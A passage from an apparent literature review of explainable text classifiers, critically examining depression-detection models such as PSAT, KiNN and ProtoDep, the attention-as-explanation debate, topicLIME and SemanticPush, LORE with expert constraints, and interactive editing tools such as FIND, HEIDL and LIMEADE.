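Five members of a university psychology department wrote explanations for 15 posts, and Dalal and colleagues compared them with PSAT's by computer. The two sets did not differ significantly in length, tone or most other features measured with the LIWC lexicon, but PSAT's explanations scored higher for "analytic" language. The psychologists' explanations averaged 0.346 on AKC, and PSAT's averaged 0.350. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the content of PSAT's explanations is "at least as good as human explanations".

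That conclusion is much too strong. The psychologists wrote explanations but did not judge any, and nobody rated which were more accurate or useful. LIWC's analytic score measures how formal and logical the style is, and GPT-3.5 wrote PSAT's paragraphs, which easily explains their score. The AKC difference is statistically significant but tiny, as the researchers acknowledge, and explanations again score higher when they are more similar to the ontology. The paper mentions two rounds of evaluation by mental health practitioners but gives no ratings, and says user acceptance needs a more systematic study.

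### Whether attention is an explanation

Dalal and colleagues call PSAT explainable by design because its highlights come from attention weights the network used, whereas LIME and SHAP rely on a separate approximation. But researchers still debate whether attention weights are valid explanations, as Mahdavinejad, Monadjemi and colleagues (2024) point out in *They Look Like Each Other*.

The dispute began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that the attention weights of several text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradient and occlusion measures of word importance. They could also often replace the weights for a text with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. If a classifier gives a text the same high score whether it attends to "the" or to "hopeless", it is hard to say that attention to "hopeless" caused the score.

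Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that replacing the weights for one text at a time proves little, because a network must learn a single way of producing weights for all texts. They trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. When this succeeded, a simpler classifier performed worse with the substitute weights than with the originals, so the originals contained information about the task. They also argued that one decision can have several valid explanations.

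Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on what the explanation is for. Attention can show a plausible route to a decision, but a practitioner who wants to know whether the classifier would still label a post as depressed without its remark about sleep needs evidence of what happens when that remark is removed. DeYoung and colleagues' comparison supports this distinction, since attention was usually more plausible than LIME but less faithful.

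As in LEXplain, the numbers for one phrase can also contain information from other phrases, so a high weight on "can't leave the bed" may partly reflect a phrase elsewhere in the post. A direct test would occlude the phrase or the whole tiredness block, but none of the paper's measures does this.

### KiNN, ProtoDep and other symptom-based models

*Deep Knowledge-infusion for Explainable Depression Detection* (Dalal, Jain and Dave, 2024) presents KiNN, which supplements the PHQ-9 ontology with a large medical thesaurus and a language model that infers everyday intentions and feelings, such as how the writer of a post is likely to react. The better of KiNN's two versions reached an F1 of 70.0% on eRisk, compared with 58.0% for MentalBERT, a language model trained on mental-health forums. On CAMS, KiNN's 44.0% was barely higher than MentalBERT's 43.0%.

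KiNN's dictionary includes phrases extracted from "all depressive posts" in the three collections used for testing. If those posts included any from the test sets, the dictionary contained information about their labels.

Its PRIMATE results are also hard to trust. For both BERT and RoBERTa, the precision, recall and F1 figures are exactly 10 points lower than in the PSAT paper, and the MCC figures are exactly 20 points lower. The eRisk figures for both models are identical in the two papers. Separate experiments are unlikely to produce such round differences, so at least one set of PRIMATE figures is probably wrong. This affects the comparison with KiNN, whose best F1 of 56.0% is far above the 45.4% its own paper gives for BERT but about level with the 55.4% in the PSAT paper. The KiNN paper's abstract says that the explanations proved informative for mental health professionals, but the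 paper reports no evaluation by such professionals.

Mahdavinejad and colleagues built ProtoDep's dictionary by asking GPT-4 for examples of how people express each PHQ-9 symptom. They averaged each symptom's examples into a starting point, or prototype, which training then moves closer to real tweets. The final layer adds up a user's similarity to the nine symptoms and to a few typical depressed and non-depressed users, so the contribution of each is exact at that step. The published version, *Towards Explainable Depression Detection* (Mahdavinejad, Adibi and colleagues, 2025), reports an average F1 of 94% on five Twitter datasets. An earlier model that uses attention for its explanations had reached 97.2%.

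These scores are little evidence of how well a classifier would screen for depression. The depressed users in the data had tweeted that they had a diagnosis, and the others had never used a word containing "depress", so a classifier could score very well by detecting that string of letters.

The researchers also compared the trained prototypes with Yazdavar and colleagues' lexicon. Each prototype was close in meaning to the experts' terms for the same symptom, but the prototypes for low mood and loss of interest were also close to the terms for other symptoms. GPT-4's original examples overlapped in the same way. A language model can evidently produce a reasonable first draft of such a lexicon, though with some overlap between symptoms. The researchers didn't run the classifier with the experts' terms in place of GPT-4's, so their results don't show whether the overlap affects predictions.

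*AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the severity of depression, takes its knowledge from Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini extracted 41,676 statements, each linking two concepts, from 183 pages. Automatic checks reduced these to 6,433, which people then helped to standardise. The network takes its values from the post and uses the outside knowledge only to determine which word pairs receive more weight, so its prediction can draw on wording that no dictionary contains. Ibrahimov and colleagues object that PSAT needs detailed posts to cover all nine symptoms, which is a fair criticism. They also object that it works only for depression, but PSAT's results on suicide risk partly answer this.

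Zirikly and Dredze (2022) had earlier used the PHQ-9 without a lexicon by training a model to predict the nine symptoms alongside depression. This approach avoids awkward entries such as "ferritin effect", but someone has to label the symptoms in the training posts.

Few of these papers report what clinicians thought of the explanations. *Process Knowledge-Infused Learning for Clinician-Friendly Explanations* (2023) describes a system that applies clinicians' diagnostic steps to a language model's output. It reached 70% agreement with users, compared with 47% for other explanation methods. Fong and colleagues' 2026 study of psychosis risk comes closest to testing explanations with and without a clinical vocabulary. Clinicians in that study rated charts of symptoms well above charts of single words. In a similar test of PSAT, clinicians would also need to see the posts, because a paragraph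 that misinterprets "tired of failure" as tiredness can seem correct without them.

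## Domain knowledge in the samples an explainer draws: topicLIME, SemanticPush and expert-guided neighbourhoods

PSAT's lexicon is part of the network, so getting its symptom-based explanations requires training a new classifier. Domain knowledge can also enter through the explainer, which leaves the classifier unchanged. LIME's explanation depends on which altered copies of a text it tries, and knowledge of which words or signals belong together can guide that choice.

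### Texts nobody would write

LIME deletes each word independently of the others. From "I can't get out of bed and nothing is fun any more", it might produce "I get of bed nothing is any" or "can't out and fun more". A classifier trained on real posts hasn't been trained to score such texts sensibly, but LIME fits its linear model to the scores the classifier gives them. Kiefer (2023), in *Human-centered Interactions with Text Classifiers*, argues that explanations based on such unlikely texts are easy to misinterpret.

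As a made-up example, suppose that "interest" and "rate" always occur together in a collection of financial news. Classifiers A and B both score a text 0.9 when it contains the two words and 0.1 when it contains neither, so they agree on every article in the collection. They differ only on broken text that contains one word without the other. A gives 0.9 to "rate" alone and 0.1 to "interest" alone, while B does the reverse. LIME would give "rate" a weight of 0.8 for A and "interest" a weight of 0.8 for B, with a weight of zero for the other word in each case. Both explanations are accurate about the broken copies, but the difference between them is irrelevant to any article in the collection.

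If LIME always deleted the two words together, the pair would get 0.8 for both classifiers, but nobody could tell which word matters. A and B would disagree on an article about a "human interest" story, and the explanation would not have shown that they could.

When LIME explains an image, it hides patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels. Kiefer needed a way to find comparable groups of words in text.

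### Grouping words with a topic model

Kiefer used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a method that Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003. A topic in LDA is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. LDA assumes that a simple random process produced every document:

1. Draw a mixture of topics θ for the document, such as 70% interest rates and 30% trade.
2. For each word, draw a topic z from the mixture.
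3. Draw the word w from that topic's probabilities.

The probability of a mixture, a set of topic choices and the resulting words is therefore

p(θ, z, w) = p(θ) · Π p(z(n) | θ) · p(w(n) | z(n))

where the product runs over the words in the document. If "discount" has a probability of 0.05 under interest rates and 0.01 under trade, each word in the example document has a chance of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.038 of being "discount". Fitting LDA means working backwards from the documents to the topics and mixtures that probably produced them. An exact solution is generally out of reach, so programs approximate it.

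LDA groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, without considering word order or meaning. Someone also has to choose the number of topics. Kiefer tried up to 30 for AG News, a collection of news articles, and kept the number with the highest coherence, a score based on how often a topic's main words appear near each other. Earlier research had found that this score matches people's ratings of topics well.

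LDA produced 13 topics, which form a learned dictionary. Most are easy to recognise, such as the one with "oil", "price", "percent", "sale", "profit" and "rate". Another has "game", "India", "Australia", "fan", "video" and "cricket", which looks like a mixture of cricket and video games.

### Removing whole topics with topicLIME

Kiefer's topicLIME assigns each word in a document to the topic in which it is most probable. Words unknown to the topic model go into a separate group. The method then makes altered copies of the document by deleting all the words in randomly chosen topics, and fits a linear model with one weight per topic.

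A classifier correctly labelled a Reuters report about the rates on a bank's short-term discount notes as "interest". LIME gave "rate" a weight of 0.157, "rates" 0.113 and "discount" 0.035. topicLIME put these three words in a topic called "Financial rates" and gave the topic a weight of 0.288, close to the 0.305 total of LIME's weights. It also put "short" and "term" under "Foreign exchange", although the report wasn't about foreign exchange.

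Names like these come from a person who looks at a topic's main words, or from a program, and they can be unreliable. In another report, about the sale of a gold-mining company, which the classifier wrongly labelled "gold", one topic contained "sold" and "acquisition". Kiefer called it "Loan and tax" in one figure and "Merger & Acquisition" in another, with the same weight of −0.086. LIME attributed the error almost entirely to the word "gold", with a weight of 0.384. topicLIME gave 0.383 to a topic called "FED, Assets & Deposits", which contained "gold" and six other words, so a reader would probably find the mistake faster in LIME's version.

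### Tests of local fidelity

Local fidelity is how closely the explainer's simple model matches the classifier near the document being explained. Kiefer measured it in three ways. The approximation error is the average difference between the two models' scores for the original document. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores, across the altered copies, that the linear model reproduces. Comprehensiveness is how much the classifier's score falls when the highest-ranked features are removed. The table shows results for XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with LIME's first and topicLIME's second.

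| Dataset | Approximation error | R² | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 52 classes | 0.0195 → 0.0076 | 0.864 → 0.951 | 0.271 → 0.302 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.0071 → 0.0032 | 0.755 → 0.798 | 0.097 → 0.112 |
| AG News | 0.0394 → 0.0342 | 0.863 → 0.884 | 0.229 → 0.277 |

topicLIME also had a lower error and a higher R² with two other classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, on all three datasets. The improvement is consistent, but it's less clear that more realistic samples caused it. Each method's R² describes its own altered copies, and topicLIME's are easier to fit. If a document has 30 different words, LIME can make over a billion different copies. If those words fall into ten topics, topicLIME can make only 1,024. Deleting random groups of words would shrink the problem just as much, and Kiefer did not try that. The third measure has a similar difficulty,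 because a topic can contain several words and deleting the top topics may remove more text than deleting the top words.

Kiefer also tested a version that deletes whole topics but reports a weight for each word. Its approximation error was lower still, 0.0053 on the Reuters data, so the gain comes from the sampling and doesn't depend on naming topics in the explanation. But the words of a topic are always present or absent together, so the samples contain no information about how to divide the weight among them.

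In another experiment on 100 Reuters documents, Kiefer compared topicLIME's ranking of topics with the ranking produced by adding up LIME's word weights within each topic. When each word belonged to only one or a few topics, the two rankings agreed most of the time for all five classifiers tested. They diverged more when topics were larger and the classifier used decision trees, which can capture cases where one word matters only in combination with another. For many classifiers, running ordinary LIME and adding up the weights afterwards would therefore give much the same ranking as topicLIME.

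People did not clearly prefer topicLIME to LIME. Kiefer showed 27 participants, mostly students of psychology or computing, ten Reuters documents with both kinds of explanation. On average, 53.3% chose topicLIME's as more helpful, but the share varied widely between documents. In a second study, 29 participants, six of whom had also taken part in the first, tried to guess the classifier's label for 15 documents, each shown with words from LIME, words from topicLIME or no explanation. Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the three conditions. Participants did well without any explanation, which left little room for improvement. The second study also showed topicLIME's words as a plain list, so it did not test the grouping. Kiefer did not choose participants in either study for their knowledge of finance or commodities.

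### Correcting topics with SemanticPush

Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid (2020) argued in *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* that a classifier and its users need a shared set of concepts before they can explain things to each other. Topics are meant to serve as these concepts, and a person should be able to answer an explanation in the same terms. Kiefer (formerly Bruckert), Hoffmann and Schmid (2022) developed SemanticPush for this purpose in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*.

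SemanticPush extends CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting published in 2019. When a CAIPI classifier gives the right label for the wrong reason, a person marks the irrelevant words. CAIPI then adds copies of the document without those words to the training data, under the same label, to teach the classifier to ignore them. This method can't teach the classifier to use new words, and it doesn't apply when the label is wrong.

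SemanticPush works as follows.

1. The system picks the unlabelled document about which the classifier is least certain.
2. The classifier labels it, and topicLIME explains the label with a few weighted topics.
3. The person gives the correct label and says which topics should count for more, which are irrelevant and which are missing.
4. The system changes the document's topic mixture accordingly. An irrelevant topic drops to zero. The share θ of a topic that should count for more becomes θ + λ·e + (1 − λ)·θ, where e is the expert's weight for the topic and λ sets how strongly that weight applies.
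5. LDA draws words from the new mixture to make new training documents, and the system retrains the classifier on them.

Suppose the report on the gold-mining company consists of 20% mergers, 50% assets and 30% other topics. The correct label is "acquisition", so the person increases the share of mergers and removes assets. With an expert weight of 0.4 for mergers and λ = 0.95, the value the researchers used, the share of mergers becomes 0.2 + 0.38 + 0.01 = 0.59. SemanticPush then rescales the shares to add up to 1, generates documents with 66% mergers and 34% other topics, and labels them "acquisition". It also generates documents for the wrongly predicted class, "gold", with more about assets and nothing about mergers, so that the classifier learns how the two classes differ.

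If the label was right but some of the reasons were wrong, the system deletes the words from irrelevant topics and adds words from topics the classifier overlooked.

The new documents have plausible combinations of words but no grammar, because LDA ignores word order. The method was designed to avoid texts nobody would write, but it still trains the classifier on lists of words. This matters little for a classifier that only counts words, but it could harm a language model that processes sentences. Kiefer and colleagues suggest adding a language model to make the documents grammatical.

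### Simulated experts

Kiefer and colleagues tested SemanticPush on AG News, with 127,600 articles in four classes, and on 7,857 Reuters documents from the most common classes. Each classifier started with 1% of the documents and went through 200 rounds of correction, with up to ten new documents per round. They compared SemanticPush with the original CAIPI, with a version they had extended to add useful words as well as remove bad ones, and with an ordinary active learner, which asks only for the correct label.

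With XGBoost, SemanticPush had a higher F1 than all three baselines on both datasets, especially early on. It reached about 90% of its final F1 after 50 rounds. With a support vector machine on the Reuters data, it led at first and then stopped improving. The original CAIPI did not consistently beat the ordinary active learner.

The researchers also examined whether the classifiers had learned to use the right words. For each test document, they took the words that a separate model ranked as most important for the correct class and measured what share appeared in LIME's explanation. With XGBoost, the share was higher for SemanticPush than for the active learner, at 71.1% against 69.0% on AG News and 76.8% against 74.1% on Reuters. Both versions of CAIPI were within a percentage point of the active learner. In further tests in the dissertation, SemanticPush brought no such gain for a multilayer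 perceptron, a simple neural network.

In these experiments, a logistic regression made the corrections in place of a human expert. The researchers trained it to predict the labels from the topics, and its largest weights determined which topics counted as relevant. Its F1 was only 0.74 on AG News and 0.71 on Reuters. The researchers attribute the stalling to some of its corrections becoming harmful as the classifiers improved.

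But this expert also knew far more than the classifier it was correcting, because the researchers had trained it on all the available documents, while the classifier began with 1% of the labels. Every correction therefore passed on a summary of thousands of labels that the ordinary active learner didn't have. The results show that SemanticPush can transfer such knowledge efficiently, at least to some classifiers, but not whether a real expert could supply it. On the Reuters data, the researchers used 100 topics because fewer gave poor accuracy, and a person would have to know that list well to notice which topic was missing.

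### Structure from experts: epidemics and fishing vessels

Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, worked with measurements instead of text and took more structure from domain knowledge. Experts used interactive charts to turn raw data into features they found meaningful. The researchers then constrained the explainer to preserve the relationships between those features.

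Their explainer was LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations). Like LIME, it makes altered copies of a case, called synthetic neighbours, and records the classifier's prediction for each. It then fits a small decision tree to these neighbours and predictions, and extracts a rule for the original prediction and rules for what would have to change to get a different one. The usual version ignores how features depend on each other when it alters them.

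One case study predicted the level of COVID-19 in 52 Spanish provinces from 64 weeks of case counts and travel data. The researchers smoothed the daily figures, grouped them by week and gave each week one of four levels for infections and one of four for mobility. A random forest classifier took these levels for the preceding six weeks as input. They chose six weeks on medical grounds, because changes in mobility take about three weeks to affect case counts and a trend takes another three weeks to become visible.

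Random alteration could produce a province that jumps from the lowest infection level to the highest in a week and back again. The constrained version changes each level according to the probability of moving from one level to another, so gradual changes are more common than sudden ones.

The other study classified the movements of 71 fishing vessels off north-west France as straight, curved, trawling, entering or leaving port, manoeuvring near port, or anchored. Experts labelled representative three-hour stretches, each described by nine features such as speed, curvature and distance from port. One constraint is arithmetic, since a vessel's minimum speed cannot exceed its median speed. The random forest was 98% accurate. Successive stretches overlapped by two hours, so this figure may be too high if the training data contained near-copies of the test cases.

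Cappuccio and colleagues say the experts' features improved performance beyond what raw data and automatic learning could achieve, but they give no figures for a classifier trained on raw data.

### Better neighbours, unconvincing rules

The researchers compared several ways of making neighbours. In the table, "distance" is the neighbours' average distance from the case being explained, and "mismatch" measures how far their distribution is from the training data's. Lower is better for both. GPT-4o wrote the programs for COVID-19 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those for the vessels, each from a description of the data and its constraints.

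| Source of neighbours | Vessels, distance | Vessels, mismatch | COVID-19, distance | COVID-19, mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 119.1 | 111.9 | 6.28 | 0.38 |
| LORE's genetic algorithm | 6.0 | 12.9 | 6.74 | 3.22 |
| Constraints | 2.2 | 13.6 | 6.59 | 1.75 |
| Constraints and genetic algorithm | 1.3 | 15.0 | 5.89 | 4.34 |
| Program by a language model | 11.9 | 8.1 | 6.49 | 2.02 |
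| Real cases from the training data | 9.7 | 5.1 | 6.28 | 0.00 |

For vessels, the constraints worked much better than random changes. Compared with LORE's genetic algorithm, they brought the neighbours closer to the case but did not make them more like the training data. Among the artificial neighbours, those from the language model's program scored best on mismatch.

In the COVID-19 results, random changes had the lowest mismatch of any artificial method, which contradicts the researchers' summary that domain knowledge produced better neighbours. The row for random changes may contain an error, though, because its distance and standard deviation are identical to those for real cases to four decimal places.

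Mismatch is also an odd test of a local explanation, because a good local sample will always differ from the full training data. For example, the neighbours of a trawling vessel should look like other trawling vessels, not the whole fleet. A more direct test would be to count impossible cases, such as vessels with a minimum speed above their median or provinces with implausible jumps, but the paper reports no such count.

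Cappuccio and colleagues expected better neighbours to produce better explanations, but report that they did not. One COVID-19 rule made a prediction from only two conditions, that infections were not at level 3 two weeks earlier and not at level 4 six weeks earlier. They object that this rule leaves out relevant features and may not match how people reason about an epidemic. They attribute this to LORE, which looks for the fewest conditions that separate the classes and treats the features as independent.

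The constraints may have made this worse. For the vessel example, the decision tree had 153 end points with random neighbours. With constrained neighbours, it had only 3 and used two of the nine features. A tree needs few splits to sort neighbours that are all very similar, so the resulting rule gives little information.

The reported rule lengths are also inconsistent. The researchers say that the constraints and GPT-4o's program gave the most concise COVID-19 rules, but in their printed example those rules have eight and ten conditions, while the rule based on real cases has five. Their statistics for the same example show a tree with a single question for the constrained version, which could not produce a rule with eight conditions.

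The paper says that the researchers displayed the rules side by side for experts to evaluate, but it reports no ratings. The researchers themselves seem to have judged the rules inadequate. Their judgment is still fairly credible because it goes against what they had hoped to find.

### Groups from an algorithm and structure from experts

LDA needs no expert and can process a large collection of documents, but it can only find words that occur together. It could not have produced the six-week window for COVID-19, which depends on knowing how long infections take to appear in the statistics. It also doesn't provide rules that must always hold, such as the ordering of a vessel's speeds.

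Much of the "human knowledge" in the neighbours, however, is a statistical summary of the data, as LDA's topics are. Experts shaped the features, but the probabilities of moving between COVID-19 levels came from the training data. For the vessels, the researchers considered the relationships too complex for an expert to state precisely, so they trained decision trees to choose which features to alter most often.

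Neither project compared the two kinds of structure on the same data. This would be easy with topicLIME, which only needs a list that assigns words to groups. For posts about depression, a clinical lexicon could supply the groups, so that topicLIME would remove "can't get out of bed" as a whole. Running the same test with LDA's topics and with random groups of the same size would show how much of the gain in fidelity depends on grouping related words, and whether an expert groups them better than an algorithm.

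## People editing a trained classifier: FIND, HEIDL and LIMEADE

SemanticPush turns a person's corrections into new training documents, but its designers tested it with a logistic regression model in place of a person. Other researchers have had people change a trained classifier. In FIND, people switch off patterns that a neural network has learned, and in HEIDL they choose and rewrite readable rules. LIMEADE lets them give advice about individual words or image patches in an explanation.

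### FIND: switching off learned patterns

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni designed *FIND* at Imperial College London. It divides a text classifier into two parts. The first turns the text into a list of numbers, called features. The second, a single final layer, multiplies the features by weights to get a score for each class. Someone who knows what each feature detects can judge whether its weights are sensible.

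Their network had 30 features, each of which responds to certain sequences of two, three or four words. A feature's value is its strongest response anywhere in the text. FIND collects the sequences that produced these responses in the training texts and displays them as a word cloud, with the strongest in the largest type. One cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his". People say which class the cloud fits, and if the final layer uses the feature for a different class, FIND can switch it off. The edited classifier computes

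p = softmax( (W ⊙ Q) · f + b )

where f is the list of features, W and b are the learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q entry by entry. The masking matrix Q starts out full of ones, and switching off feature *i* replaces its column with zeros.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a biography of a female surgeon gives a feature for "she" a value of 3 and a feature for "performs surgery" a value of 2. If "she" counts only towards *nurse* and "performs surgery" only towards *surgeon*, each with a weight of 1, the classifier predicts *nurse* with a probability of 0.73. With "she" switched off, it predicts *surgeon* with a probability of 0.88. FIND then retrains only the final layer on the original data, so that the remaining features can make up for the loss. With two classes, that layer has just 62 weights.

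### Edits by crowd workers

Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each word cloud, and the researchers averaged every result over three networks. To check first whether such judgments were meaningful, they trained networks on 500 restaurant reviews, had workers rate how well each cloud fitted the class it supported, and switched off ten features at a time. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was .732 with all features on. It fell to .676 without the ten best-rated features and to .710 without the middle ten, but rose to .743 without the ten worst, a rise well within the variation between runs. With networks trained on 100 product reviews in four categories, the three groups of features ranked in the same order, but removing even the worst-rated group lowered F1 slightly, from .829 to .821.

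The ratings were much less informative for an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. On the restaurant reviews, removing its best-rated features lowered F1 by .001, less than removing the worst-rated ones did. The researchers suspect that their word clouds didn't describe this network's features accurately.

The second experiment addressed gender bias. One set of networks classified biographies as a surgeon's or a nurse's, and another classified tweets as abusive or not. Workers were instructed not to treat gender words as evidence for either class. The table reports the same two gaps as in the identity-term tests, this time for texts with male or female words.

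| Classifier and editor | Features switched off | Macro F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, unedited | 0 | .950 | .250 | .338 |
| Biographies, crowd workers | 11.3 | .934 | .163 | .149 |
| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | .933 | .118 | .085 |
| Tweets, unedited | 0 | .783 | .232 | .212 |
| Tweets, crowd workers | 12 | .770 | .303 | .220 |
| Tweets, one annotator | 18 | .743 | .205 | .184 |

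The workers' edits reduced bias in the biography classifier but increased it in the tweet classifier. Many of the tweet classifier's features had learned abuse and gender together, in sequences such as "these girls are terrible". Workers reasonably called these word clouds abusive, so the features stayed on. The researchers then asked one annotator to switch off every feature whose main sequences contained a gender word. This reduced both gaps, but F1 on the tweets fell by four points.

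The paper doesn't describe this annotator, but anyone with a list of gender words could have followed the rule. The improvement therefore probably came from the stricter instructions rather than better judgment.

The third experiment tested classifiers on texts from a different source. The researchers trained networks on the same "Christianity" and "Atheism" newsgroup posts that LIME's designers had used, but without headers and footers. The networks still relied on people's names, such as Keith and Gregg. Based on workers' answers, the researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. F1 fell from .853 to .828 on other newsgroup posts but rose from .731 to .799 on web pages about the two subjects, where those names don't help.

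A sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews had subtler faults. One feature responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which often occur in positive reviews. Switching off six features raised F1 from .695 to .701 on music reviews and from .793 to .797 on reviews of mixed products.

Neither of these last two experiments included a control in which the researchers switched off the same number of random features. Penalizing random words sometimes improves a classifier as much as penalizing words based on people's choices, so part of the gain on new texts could have a similar cause. The large drop in gender bias would be harder to explain that way.

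### HEIDL and RulesLearner: choosing and editing rules

*HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) used rules, which can be stated exactly, whereas a word cloud only hints at what a feature does. The rules found sentences in legal contracts that concern communication between the parties, such as "Notices may be transmitted electronically". Each rule combines several conditions. For example, a rule for purchases might require a verb that is in the past tense and appears in a dictionary of buying verbs. The system had 183 possible conditions, based on grammar and on 33 hand-made dictionaries.

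A neural method learned 188 weighted rules from 28,174 labelled sentences in IBM's procurement contracts. When a sentence matches a rule, the rule's weight counts as evidence for the label. HEIDL replaces these rules with a shorter, unweighted list in which one match is enough to assign the label. Editors can sort the rules by accuracy, read up to four correct and four incorrect matches for each, and add or drop conditions. HEIDL immediately shows how each change would affect the results on the training data.

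The editors were four IBM data scientists who knew legal contracts. The researchers call them domain experts, but their main expertise was text analysis rather than law. Each spent about 30 minutes and kept between five and eight rules.

*A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the same interface under the name RulesLearner. The contracts, rules and scores match, so the two papers probably report the same trial. The RulesLearner paper adds two people who wrote rules from scratch in a version of the interface without the learned rules. The table shows F1 on 1,259 sentences from other companies' contracts.

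| Model | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| All 188 learned rules with weights, unedited | 67 |
| LSTM | 44 |
| Top learned rules, selected automatically | 41 |
| Edited rules, average of the four editors | 32 |
| Edited rules, best editor | 55 |
| Edited rules, all four editors combined | 55 |
| Rules from scratch, engineer with similar experience | 22 |
| Rules from scratch, expert with over ten years' experience | 56 |

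In *HEIDL*'s main result, all four editors' rules together scored 55% and the LSTM scored 44%, but the average editor's rules did worse than the LSTM. The unedited rules with weights did better than any edited version. Editing therefore made the model much shorter and more readable but lowered the score by at least 12 points.

Yang and colleagues report that F1 rises with the number of editors, from 32% for one to 52% for three and 55% for four. Much of this rise comes from the best editor, who scored 55% alone. Every team of three that included this editor also scored 55%, and the remaining team scored 42%. Yang and colleagues also write that teams of three beat the LSTM by 35.58% to 43.72%, but these are the LSTM's lowest and highest F1 scores. The teams' actual lead was 8 to 16 percentage points.

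The comparison with rules written from scratch is encouraging but very small. Three of the four editors beat the engineer with similar experience, who scored 22%, and the best nearly matched the ten-year expert. But a different engineer might have scored much higher or lower. The weakest editor scored only 11%, though her rules scored 78% on the training data. She said in an interview that she had not worked on the communication category before. The researchers conclude that editors need domain knowledge to recognise rules that will hold for other companies' contracts, which is plausible but based on one person's remark.

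### LIMEADE: turning advice into training examples

When a classifier is made of rules, editing a rule changes the classifier. A LIME explanation, however, is a separate linear model, so changing a word's weight in it doesn't change the classifier. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to pass such changes on to any classifier that can learn from new examples.

1. LIME or a similar method explains a decision in terms of readable features, such as words or patches of an image.
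2. A person marks one of these features as evidence for or against the class.
3. The system finds or creates examples that contain the feature, and labels all of them according to the advice.
4. It gives more weight to examples that resemble the original case, because advice may not apply elsewhere. "BERT", for instance, is a language model in computer-science papers but can be a gene in biology papers.
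5. It adds these pseudo-examples to the training data and retrains the classifier.

If a classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder, a person can mark the patch with the skis as evidence against *skateboard*. LIMEADE then retrieves images with similar patches and adds them as negative examples. Some of these labels will be wrong, since a picture of skis could also contain a skateboard.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 20 kinds of object, including giraffes, forks and motorcycles. Each classifier started with one positive and one negative image, and accuracy averaged 66.8%. The researchers then either added two more labelled images or used two new images to give advice. A program gave the advice instead of people. For positive images it used existing outlines of the objects, and for negative images it marked the patch with the most influence on LIME's explanation. LIMEADE added the 50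 nearest matches from a pool of almost 20,000 unlabelled images.

Labels raised accuracy by 8.21 points on average and advice by 9.33. Advice did better for 16 of the 20 objects, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven of them. The largest difference was for motorcycles, where labels added 9.4 points and advice added 16.0. For scissors, labels did significantly better. When the classifiers started with ten images, the gains were 0.88 points from labels and 0.63 from advice. The researchers suggest that advice is most useful when there is so little training data that chance patterns mislead the classifier.

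Even the small advantage with two images may not come from the advice, because only LIMEADE used the unlabelled pool. A fairer baseline would also have added images similar to the two new ones, without any advice about patches.

For text, the researchers added LIMEADE to Semantic Sanity, a public website that recommends computer-science papers. The site ranks papers instead of sorting them into classes, but the method is the same. Four terms under each paper explain the recommendation, and users can ask for more or less of each. The system then averages the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent to create one artificial paper, which it labels as liked or disliked.

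Twenty-one people who read computer-science papers each built two lists of recommendations on a topic of their choice, one with LIMEADE and one by rating papers only. They then rated new recommendations from both lists without knowing which system had produced each. They rated the recommendations made without LIMEADE slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. They felt more in control with LIMEADE.

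In a simulation based on 30 real users' lists, LIMEADE improved the ranking by .015 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the system had two rated papers, and by .005 when it had ten. The test favored LIMEADE because it used all the terms a user had ever rated, about four on average, even when the system had only two papers. Rating the same number of extra papers helped about as much, so the study doesn't show that advice improves recommendations more than ordinary ratings do.

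Repeated advice also left users with fewer new terms to rate. A user who asked for more about "fairness" got more papers on fairness, whose explanations featured "fairness" again. The researchers changed the system to choose terms partly at random, which gave users more to respond to but meant that the displayed terms were no longer always the most influential.

### How often studies use real people and real faults

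In their 2021 survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compare 15 studies that used people's feedback on explanations to correct language-processing models. Seven recruited selected participants, three used crowd workers, four simulated the feedback, and one did not report its method. Ten dealt with faults that occurred naturally in the data, such as punctuation that happened to predict a class. Three planted wrong labels. Four created faults by training on too few examples, two of which are also among the ten.

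Real people worked on naturally occurring faults in eight of the 15 studies. All three studies with planted label errors also simulated the people. In one, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, then used the true labels as the "human" corrections. Such tests are quick and cheap, but they leave out the mistakes, disagreements and frustration of real editors.

Naturally occurring faults can also be too easy to fix. Five studies used the newsgroup posts, and the survey cites the criticism that simple clean-up, such as deleting punctuation and names, would remove many of the faults studied in this kind of research. All 15 studies used English text, and none measured the total resources needed to produce explanations, collect feedback and update the model. The survey doesn't record how many participants were domain experts.

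### Editing language models

Only two of the 15 studies edited pre-trained language models. Methods like FIND are hard to apply to these models because they have many more features to inspect; BERT, for example, has 768 before its final layer. One feature may also respond to several unrelated patterns, so switching it off can remove useful information along with the fault.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, dealt with mixed features by using a learned dictionary. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set:

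x = Σ f(i) · v(i) + b + ε

Here x is the list of numbers at one point in the model, v(i) is a pattern, f(i) is its strength (usually zero), b is a constant, and ε is what the patterns don't capture. The dictionary has 64 times as many patterns as x has numbers, and each pattern tends to have a narrower meaning than an ordinary feature.

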